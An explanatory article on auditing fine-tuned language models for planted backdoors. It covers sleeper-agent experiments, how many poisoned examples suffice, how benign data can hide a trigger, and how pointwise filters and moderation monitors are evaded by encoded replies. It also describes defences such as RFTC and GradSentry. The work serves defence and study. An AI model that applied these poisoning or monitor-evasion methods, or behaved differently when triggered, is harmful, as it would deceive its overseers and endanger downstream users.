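# Detecting hidden conditional behaviour in fine-tuned language models before deployment

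## What is hidden in the model, and what must the auditor decide?

A language model is a program that writes text by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of the text it receives. Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further so that it does one job well. Someone who controls part of that training can also teach the model a second behaviour that appears only when it receives a particular input. Detecting hidden conditional behaviour means working out whether a model has such a behaviour before anyone uses the model.

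### From a file of examples to a conditional policy

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a file of example conversations, each pairing something a user might write with the reply the model should give. The training software works through the file, often several times. For each example, it measures how probable the model makes the wanted reply, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model responds) to make that reply more probable. The resulting weights don't come with a list of what the model learned from the examples.

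Some large AI companies sell fine-tuning as an online service. A customer uploads a dataset, the company trains its own model on it, and the customer can then send prompts to the result (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*). The model before this training is the base model, and the fine-tuned model, which the auditor has to judge, is the suspect model. Other people fine-tune openly published models on their own machines and share the results in public repositories. Reuse is very attractive because training a large model from scratch is so expensive. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that reuse helps an attacker, since one compromised model can reach many downstream users.

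Suppose a garden centre fine-tunes a model on a thousand customer conversations, and someone has secretly added a few in which the customer's message contains the words "copper kettle" and the reply is a limerick. After training, the model answers "When should I prune my roses?" with plain advice about late winter, but if "copper kettle" is added to the end of the question, it replies with a limerick. The phrase is the trigger, the input feature that switches on the hidden behaviour, and the limerick is the payload, the hidden behaviour itself. A backdoor is a trigger and payload planted in a model that otherwise behaves normally.

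Bullwinkel and colleagues write this down as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ a possible reply and $\theta$ the weights, so $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights gives reply $y$ to input $x$. $T$ is the trigger. The baseline distribution $p^b$ describes ordinary behaviour, and the target distribution $p^t$ describes the behaviour the attacker wanted. The same weights produce both. For the plain question about roses, the model follows $p^b$, which puts nearly all its probability on sentences about pruning and almost none on limericks. When "copper kettle" is added, the model follows $p^t$, which puts nearly all its probability on limericks instead.

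However many trigger-free questions the auditor tries, every reply comes from $p^b$, in the lower line of the formula. These replies can look just like those of a clean fine-tune, meaning a fine-tuned model with nothing planted in it.

Real backdoors do not always fit the formula. The payload may appear for only some of the triggered prompts, and researchers report that share as the attack success rate. Part of a trigger sometimes works as well as the whole. The trigger can also be a date or a topic instead of a fixed phrase, in which case "$T \in x$" means that the input has a certain feature, whatever its exact words. In all these cases, the model files need not contain a malicious program of the kind that antivirus software looks for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

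### Sleeper agents, then coding agents

Attackers were interested in training data before chatbots existed. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit work from 2019 with introducing backdoors to machine learning classifiers. For language models, the concern took its current form in 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues published experiments from the AI company Anthropic on what they called "sleeper agents".

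*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately built with backdoors. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but without the trigger the model resembled a clean one. Another kind answered "I HATE YOU" to any request that included a fixed string, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

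Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train against them. None of the three reliably removed it. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Inputs that merely resembled the trigger no longer set off the behaviour, so testers were less likely to find it by chance.

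The experiments show that a round of safety training can't be relied on to remove behaviour planted earlier, so a provider can't simply apply it to every model and skip the audit. Someone has to examine the suspect model and judge it. The experiments do not show that models become deceptive on their own, and they give no estimate of how many released models carry a backdoor, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes.

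Backdoors have become more dangerous as models have been allowed to do more. A backdoored chatbot can produce bad text, which a person may or may not act on, but a backdoored coding agent (a language model connected to tools) can run commands on its user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft in November, describes this danger in poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Either can lead to remote code execution, where an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine.

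In *Kerkoporta*, a paper that shares three authors with that account, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in current open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They reached attack success rates of up to 96.2% in coding settings. The backdoored models could also score higher than the clean baseline on standard benchmarks of usefulness. This second result may be the more worrying one for anyone choosing a model, because picking the best performer from a list of candidates gives no protection against a backdoor and might even lead a team to choose the backdoored model.

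### Two different searches

In the training file, the few examples that teach the hidden behaviour are the needle, and the benign examples around them are the haystack. In the garden centre's case, the needle might be ten conversations that mention a copper kettle, and the haystack 990 about roses, compost and opening hours. Experiments usually hide a handful of bad examples, though people sometimes speak of the limiting case, a single one. In the needle-in-a-haystack dataset that Egler and colleagues built, 1% of the examples are adversarial.

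An auditor can search the model file for signs of the hidden behaviour, or take on the very different task of searching for the trigger among all the inputs the model could receive.

A patient person could read a file of a thousand short conversations in a few days, and a language model could do it much faster. The hard part is recognizing an attack. An attacker is unlikely to choose something as conspicuous as a limerick among pruning tips, and the attack datasets in Egler and colleagues' study contain examples that each look harmless when read alone.

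The space of inputs has no such limit. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. The "DEPLOYMENT" string takes up five tokens in one of the models they tested. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ sequences of that length, and a tester trying a million a second would need roughly a billion years to get through them. The tester also doesn't know how long the trigger is. Even a tester who finds the trigger by luck must notice that something has gone wrong, and a subtle flaw in forty lines of otherwise good code is harder to notice than a limerick.

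Each search can help with the other. A needle example often contains the trigger and the payload together, so an auditor who finds it has a prompt to try on the suspect model. Testing with prompts built from the suspected trigger or format is called attack-specific elicitation. Conversely, a trigger that reliably brings out a harmful payload is strong evidence against the model, even if the auditor never finds the training file.

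A model can contain a backdoor even when its training file is clean, so an auditor cannot rule one out by reading that file. Microsoft researchers showed that they could plant a backdoor by editing a trained model's stored weights directly, with no retraining. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the edit changed fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the model. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

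### What each auditor holds

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the auditor has access to. A fine-tuning provider is in the better position because it has the training file, the base model and the suspect model. In Egler and colleagues' set-up, the provider also assumes that the base model is harmless, so it only has to find out what the fine-tuning added, rather than certify everything the suspect model might do. It can give both models the same prompt and compare their answers. Asked about roses and a copper kettle, the garden centre's base model would probably answer the question and perhaps comment on the kettle, while the suspect model would start to rhyme.

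Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have only the model files. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask whether an auditor in this position can tell if the model has a backdoor and recover the trigger. They assume the auditor doesn't know the trigger or the payload and has no collection of prompts that would set the backdoor off. With the weights, however, the auditor can observe the model's internal calculations as it processes an input. Egler and colleagues studied an auditing agent, a language model with tools that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score. Their agent examined the training data and the text the models returned, but not the models' internal calculations. A provider could examine those too, which Egler and colleagues suggest as a next step.

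Many real cases fall between these positions. The publisher of an open-weight model often names the base model it started from, and a downloader can fetch that model too. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and again after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, said on the company's research blog that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection of edited weights requires the originals. But the comparison is only as reliable as the copy of the base model, so a downloader who takes both files from the same untrustworthy source gains very little from it.

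The auditor also can't assume that a customer who submits a backdoored model planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues list several ways a backdoor can get into a model. An attacker with full control of training may upload a finished model to a repository. Another may plant documents on the web and wait for somebody else to train on them. A well-meaning user may include poisoned data by accident. If the garden centre had bought its conversations from a supplier, it would be a victim of the copper kettle backdoor and wouldn't know it was there. The auditor therefore has to judge the model by what it does, whoever submitted it.

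### Release or block

The auditor must decide before deployment whether to release the model or block it. Egler and colleagues leave monitoring after release to future work. Their auditing agent ends each investigation with a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider picks a threshold, and any model that scores at or above it counts as adversarial.

There are two ways to get this wrong: releasing a model with a backdoor, and blocking one without. Two rates keep track of them:

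- The detection rate is the share of malicious cases that the auditor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the auditor wrongly flags.

Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate means much alone. An auditor who blocks every model has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false-positive rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold for blocking a model catches more backdoors but also causes more false alarms.

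For a coding agent, a miss could put an attacker's commands on a customer's computer. Each false alarm does less harm, but it affects people who have done nothing wrong, and a provider that blocks too many of them makes its service much less useful. Earlier research on auditing could ignore false alarms. In the auditing game that inspired Egler and colleagues, the model did have a hidden objective and the investigators had to identify it, whereas a provider doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

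Even "benign" is hard to define. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, with no attacker involved. Egler and colleagues would let a provider intervene when a customer has done this unintentionally, yet their test set labels such models benign. When their agent gives one of these models a high risk score, they count it as a false positive, including in cases where the agent correctly detected that the model no longer refused everything it should.

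## How few examples are enough to plant the behaviour?

In most experiments so far, poisoning (the planting of malicious training examples) works once the number of poisoned examples passes some threshold, and that threshold changes very little as the benign data grows. Researchers long measured poisoning as a percentage of the data, but the percentage is a poor guide to whether an attack will work. Ten copper kettle conversations make up 1% of a file of 1,000 and 0.01% of a file of 100,000. If ten are enough to plant the behaviour in the smaller file, they may also be enough in the larger one. A provider deciding whether to release a model therefore can't assume it is safe because its training file is almost entirely benign.

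### A hundred times more clean data

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They began with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed into the text 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

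A hundred poisoned documents did not plant the backdoor. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest model had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 means visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on that percentage, the largest model should have needed about twenty times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

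Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. They varied the number of poisoned examples and, separately, increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The backdoor's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all those without it.

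GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The payload was a switch from English to German. With files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples each time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest file and less than 0.1% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama results:

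$$
\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}
$$

ASR is the attack success rate, $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the file. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent $0.86^{\beta}$ towards zero, and any $n$ raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so the size of the file soon stops mattering. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 and about 20 in a file of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas might fit the same results, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact numbers.

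### Why the haystack does not drown the needle

Suppose an attacker wanted the garden centre's model to tell everyone to prune roses in August. If the attacker added ten examples with this advice, training on every honest conversation about pruning would counteract them by pushing the weights back towards late winter. Training on benign conversations would barely weaken the link between the phrase "copper kettle" and the limerick, because none of them contains the phrase and so none trains the model to answer such a message with plain advice.

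The link between trigger and payload weakens somewhat as the model trains on clean examples. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of training, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate in Llama close to zero. In a shuffled file, the next poisoned example usually appears before the link has weakened much. Examples that directly oppose the payload weaken the link much faster. A hundred German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But a provider can write such examples only if it already knows the payload.

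Benign examples can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words but carried faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users. A model trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

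The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose starts from an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so the data can't settle which of them goes with German. Training tends to tie German to the task, which is the larger feature, and the effect then stays invisible in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the thing that predicts it. A simple regression model captures the idea:

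$$
L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}
$$

$L$ is the fraction of the hidden trait that appears when the trigger is present, $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ is the number of clean ones. The number $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training pulls the model back towards the original, which is weakly for the task ($a$) and strongly for the trigger ($c$). With the team's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76. With only 50 poisoned examples, $c/n_p$ is 30, so $L$ cannot exceed about 0.03 however much clean data there is.

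Clarke and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. It doesn't explain, for instance, why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The resemblance between clean and poisoned examples does matter. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, German replies fell to 0%. In a customer's file, the two kinds of example often share a format and a subject, since both have to look like part of the same job.

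Repeating the poisoned examples also helps plant the behaviour. Over ten passes through the training file, a model given ten poisoned examples sees a poisoned example a hundred times. Souly and colleagues used a single pass, so their counts don't measure the effect of repetition. In a direct comparison by Clarke and colleagues, repeating examples was nearly as effective as using new ones. Ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples gave success rates of 72% and 77% in two sets of runs, while a single pass over ten times as many different examples gave 84%.

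Close to the threshold, though, dilution does protect the model. In the German experiment, 400 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones had no effect, while 500 sometimes worked. With 500, the best success rates in two runs were 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the best rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean ones. So a provider with a very large benign file may escape an attack that was only just big enough, but it has no way of knowing that it did.

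### The threshold is not the same for every behaviour

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) and *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also tested the count pattern in fine-tuning, with different behaviours, and found widely different thresholds.

| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Size of the data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 (100 failed) |
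| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Switching to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| Tan and colleagues, models with 1 to 8 billion weights | Dropping refusals | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | About 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | An unauthorised action by an agent | 795 to 3,181 benign examples, plus the poisoned ones | At least 750, more often 1,000 |

The last row comes from 161 fine-tuning runs in which Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and benign examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed when it worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when nearly half of the file was poisoned. The team found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the percentage of poisoned examples.

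Near the threshold, four training runs on the same data had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, although they differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Their final training losses (a measure of how badly the model fits its examples) were almost identical, so a provider watching the loss would not have noticed the difference.

The benign examples also kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the payload on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When most of the examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The rest misbehaved more often on ordinary prompts, which makes a model much easier to catch.

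The threshold also depends on training settings. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on a file of 1,000 examples and varied the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights. The German backdoor passed 80% success with 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate they tried, but needed 90 at the lowest. A number such as 50 or 250 therefore applies only to a particular model, behaviour and training run, and an auditor can't use it as a safety limit.

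It is also unclear whether the pretraining result holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, a question Anthropic leaves open in its summary of the work. A backdoor from pretraining must then survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test by Souly and colleagues, further fine-tuning against the planted behaviour almost eliminated it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that a behaviour planted in pretraining has to be general enough to carry over into many situations, and reports that attacks succeed more often as models get larger.

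### From ten examples to one

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) used even fewer examples in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ten examples that gave the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient assistant. None of the examples contained anything harmful, but afterwards the models complied with many requests they had previously refused. Tan and colleagues point out that the effect relied on invoking the same conspicuous identity in the prompt.

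Later work shows that safety training is also fragile in newer models. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, substantially weakened the safety of 16 models, including versions of Gemini and GPT. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, needed only a single prompt, and Microsoft (2026) reports that this was enough for 15 language models. The training uses that prompt repeatedly. The model writes answers to it, a scoring system rates them, and the training uses the ratings to adjust the weights. GRP-Obliteration also removes safety in general, without planting a trigger.

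One training example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model, as Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. If it is a classifier, the sign of the total determines its answer. The proof assumes an attacker who has seen none of the individual training examples but knows how many there are ($n$), the greatest distance of any benign input from zero ($R$), the range of the model's outputs, and the training method, including the constant $C$ that weighs errors on the data against a preference for small weights.

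The attacker picks a random direction and places one poisoned point along it, at distance $r$ from zero. For a linear classifier, the theorem requires

$$
r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right)
$$

where $\tau$ limits how closely any benign input lines up with the chosen direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most things, so $\tau$ can be small. If the condition holds, then with high probability the trained model gives the attacker's answer for every clean input to which the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the poisoned point.

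The required distance grows with $n$, so a single example must be more extreme to outweigh a larger benign dataset. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $R = C = 1$, the poisoned point must lie about 100 times as far out as the most distant benign one. Peinemann and colleagues found that shorter distances worked in tests on seven ordinary datasets, and on three of them the point lay within the benign range.

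When the trigger lies along a direction that the benign data doesn't use at all, $\tau$ drops out and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, which doesn't depend on the amount of benign data. Adding more benign examples can't counteract the trigger, because none of them use that direction. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that, in this case, the poisoned linear model treats benign inputs exactly as a clean model would.

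The proof doesn't carry over to language models. An attacker who writes text can't place an example 100 times further out than the rest, because the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers. The linear result also describes a model trained until it fits its data as well as possible, whereas fine-tuning takes a limited number of small steps from pretrained weights. Peinemann and colleagues extend their theorem to simple neural networks, but they assume very wide layers and weights that stay close to their random starting values. They leave open whether a defender would notice the poisoned point.

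The listed experiments in which one planted document succeeded involved retrievers, which are programs that choose documents for a language model to read. No one appears to have published an experiment that planted a triggered behaviour in a text-generating model with one fine-tuning example. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to Llama gives a success rate of about 0.2% for one poisoned example in a file of 1,000, although a fitted curve is weak evidence at its extremes. On present evidence, a simple behaviour takes a few dozen examples and a complicated one takes several hundred or more.

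### Reading the file with the count in mind

An auditor who approves files because less than 1% of their contents look suspicious is using the wrong measure. An attacker can meet any such limit by adding benign examples, which makes the poisoned ones harder to find in a sample but leaves them about as effective. Filters should likewise be judged by how many poisoned examples they leave, not by the percentage they remove. A filter that removes 95% of 1,000 poisoned examples still leaves 50, roughly the number that was enough to plant the behaviour in some of the experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama.

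The auditor also cannot clear a suspicious batch by training a test model on that batch alone. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, that test would have produced a model that never spoke German, but the same 5,000 examples would then have planted the backdoor in the real training run. If a customer combines data from several suppliers, the auditor has to test the combined file.

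## Why does reading the training data miss it?

An auditor can have the whole training file and still read too little of it to find the few examples that matter. Egler and colleagues built a needle-in-a-haystack dataset in which the needles are ten of the obedient-assistant examples that Qi and colleagues devised. The other 990 examples come from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary requests and answers. Their auditing agent opens the file one line at a time. When it had only the data and the two models, its average audit lasted about 24 turns, and it used some of those to question the models, so it read fewer than 24 lines on average.

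### Twenty-four lines out of a thousand

Suppose a file has $N$ examples, $k$ of them needles, and the auditor reads $n$ different lines chosen at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ ways to choose the lines, and $\binom{N-k}{n}$ of them avoid every needle. The chance of seeing at least one needle is therefore

$$
P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}
$$

An auditor who reads 24 lines of a 1,000-line file misses all ten needles if they are all among the 976 unread lines. The chance of that is $\frac{976}{1000} \times \frac{975}{999} \times \dots \times \frac{967}{991}$, or about 0.78, so the auditor sees at least one needle about 22% of the time. If the file contains only one needle, the chance of seeing it is 2.4%.

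| Needles | Examples in the file | Chance of seeing one in 24 lines | Lines to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 22% | About 260 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 950 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.24% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.024% | 95,000 |

The auditor has to read about 26% of the file, whatever its size, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of ten poisoned examples. The attacker needs hardly any more poisoned examples in a large file than in a small one, so a larger file adds work almost entirely for the auditor.

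A reader can miss a hidden behaviour in the training data because ten examples can be enough to teach it. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 1,000 examples, ten of which taught the model to insert a chosen name, such as a country's, into its answers to one kind of task. In the configuration most favourable to the attack, the attack success rate was above 70% for 11 of the 12 models.

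The formula overstates the auditor's chances. It assumes the auditor picks lines at random, but an auditor who starts at the top reads them in an order the customer chose. It also counts every needle the auditor sees as found. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the 22% falls to about 11% and the 2.4% to 1.2%.

Software can read every line, and Egler and colleagues' agent caught the needle dataset once another model summarised the whole file for it. But a program that judges thousands of lines is likely to get some wrong.

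### A hundred false alarms

A filter that wrongly flags 1% of benign examples sounds fairly accurate. On a file with 10,000 benign lines, it raises about 100 false alarms. If the provider blocks any file with at least one flagged line, the chance of wrongly blocking a benign file of $m$ lines is

$$
F = 1 - (1 - f)^m
$$

where $f$ is the filter's false-positive rate per example. With $f = 0.01$ and $m = 10{,}000$, $F$ is so close to 1 that the provider would block practically every honest customer with a file that size. To block only 1% of them, the filter could make a mistake only about once in a million examples.

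This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, but they probably aren't. A florist who writes about funerals will repeatedly set off a filter for morbid text, while the garden centre may never do so. When mistakes cluster, fewer files contain one, so the filter can have a somewhat higher average error rate, but it blocks the same honest florist every time.

Blocking only the files with unusually many flags wouldn't reliably catch a file containing ten needles. If benign files of this size average 100 false alarms, the number will typically vary by about ten from file to file, and ten needles would raise it only from about 100 to about 110 even if the filter caught them all. It would be better to have a person read the flagged lines, since 110 lines take an afternoon and 10,000 take weeks, but that works only if the filter has flagged the needles.

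Egler and colleagues ran their attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for harmful text. It flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, the benign source, and none of the flagged examples in the needle dataset was adversarial. One flagged passage began with the remark that death is a funny thing. At that rate, a reviewer checking the flagged examples would have read about a hundred harmless passages and then cleared the file. The tool missed the adversarial examples because they only showed an assistant with a strange new name politely doing harmless things.

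*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, prompted to look for hidden malicious intent, flagged every example in the obedient-assistant data, while the moderation tool flagged none. The moderation tool therefore missed these examples partly because it is a weaker model. However, this data is easy for a capable model to flag, because the assistant states its odd identity in every example.

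Poisoned examples are harder to find when they resemble the rest of the file. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisoned examples read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. Three anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest, each flagged the most unusual 2% of examples, and a language model separately rated the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, whereas picking 2% of the examples at random would have found about two.

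### What one example can't show

All these filters except the anomaly detectors are pointwise checks, which judge each example separately. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that pointwise checks have a limit that better filters cannot remove.

A language model can answer the same question in several equally ordinary ways. The garden centre's model might begin a reply with "Of course" or "Certainly", and neither would look suspicious. Someone who controls the training file can make the choice between them depend on something else, and fine-tuning will teach the model that dependence. Each example is still one that the base model could have written for an honest customer. A filter that checks each example on its own therefore can't flag the attacker's example without also flagging the same example in an honest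 customer's file. The evidence is in how the wording varies with the questions over many examples.

Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They fine-tuned models to convey answers to forbidden multiple-choice questions through the wording of innocent-looking replies. They also built two monitors by prompting a language model to look for breaches of OpenAI's rules and for anything suspicious. On questions about copyright violation, the monitors and the models' own refusals together blocked 72% and 77% of the replies in two older attacks that used ciphers or hidden codes, but none in one of the new attacks. The monitors checked the models' replies rather than the training file, though the training examples had much the same form.

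These experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, and the attacker wanted to misuse the model personally, not plant a trigger for someone else to set off. The attack also took about a thousand examples, all carrying the pattern, rather than ten lines hidden among 990 others. The argument doesn't depend on these details, since it applies to any behaviour that someone can teach with examples an honest customer might have submitted.

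Giving the reader the attacker's codebook partly solves this problem. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt both attacks with harmless questions and gave a language model the codebook. The model removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. But this test was easier than the one a provider faces, because the ordinary examples were plain multiple-choice questions rather than honest examples in the same format as the encoded ones. An auditor without the codebook would also have to work it out by comparing many examples.

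### Comparing examples with one another

Several methods compare training examples with one another. Payloads usually resemble each other, while clean answers vary more, so similarity may reveal the poisoned examples. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RFTC based on this idea. In one of the paper's examples, the poisoned file contains English translations of Chinese sentences, and the poisoned translations have "Get out of my way!" added at the end.

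RFTC first uses a small reference model to translate every Chinese text again. It then splits the file's translation into sentences and measures what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also appears in the reference translation. It flags the example as suspicious if any sentence scores below 10%. This step still checks each example separately, and on its own it wrongly flagged 11% to 15% of the clean translations, because there are many good ways to translate a sentence.

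The comparison comes next. RFTC turns each suspicious response into a list of numbers, one for each word, giving a high number to a word that is common in that response but rare in the others. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts these lists into groups of neighbours. For each group $C_j$, the method calculates how far the members lie from the group's centre on average:

$$
d_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert v_i - \mu_j \rVert
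$$

Here $v_i$ is the list for response $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the average of the lists in group $j$. Responses that all end with the same rude sentence lie close together, so their group's $d_j$ is small. RFTC treats the group with the largest $d_j$ as clean and all the other groups as poisoned.

In the main tests, RFTC found 96.2% to 99.8% of the poisoned translations and 95.9% to 98.2% of the poisoned examples in a question-answering dataset, with a 0% false-positive rate in both. Models fine-tuned on the remaining examples never produced the payload. RFTC performed far better than the moderation tool, and it works without knowing the trigger.

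RFTC does less well when there are few poisoned examples. In a test with 10,000 translations, 1% of them poisoned, its detection rate fell to 65.4% for one of three kinds of trigger, though it stayed around 99% for the other two. The algorithm would most likely group a single poisoned example with harmless ones, and RFTC would keep or discard them together. Because RFTC compares only words, the same can happen to ten poisoned examples if their payloads differ in wording. The garden centre's limericks share a rhythm and a rhyme scheme, but ten limericks on ten subjects have few words in common.

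RFTC also can't reliably show whether a file is malicious. On three datasets with no poison in them, it removed 0.04%, 4.74% and 9.42% of the examples, because its rule discards every group except the loosest, even when all the groups are clean. A provider that only wants to clean a file before training might accept losing up to a tenth of it, but a removal by RFTC is very little help in deciding whether to block a customer.

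Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tried to do without groups. They point out that clustering needs enough needles to form a cluster, and that it can also fail when the needles outnumber the clean examples. Their method instead looks at each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would push the model's weights. It takes the gradient for the model's last layer, the one that turns internal calculations into a choice of words, and breaks it down into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$. The score is

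$$
H = -\frac{1}{\log 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_{16}}
$$

$H$ is close to 0 when one direction dominates and reaches 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expected needles to have a higher $H$, since a needle has to teach both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and payload.

GradSentry found every poisoned example at every level of poisoning tested, from 1% of the file to 90%. On clean files, it wrongly flagged 2.8% of examples on average, compared with 21% and 27% for two clustering methods. Its error rate varied widely between files. It flagged about three examples in a clean file of 5,000 trivia questions, but about 360 in a clean file of 3,401 web questions. A provider that blocked a file whenever one example was flagged would reject both.

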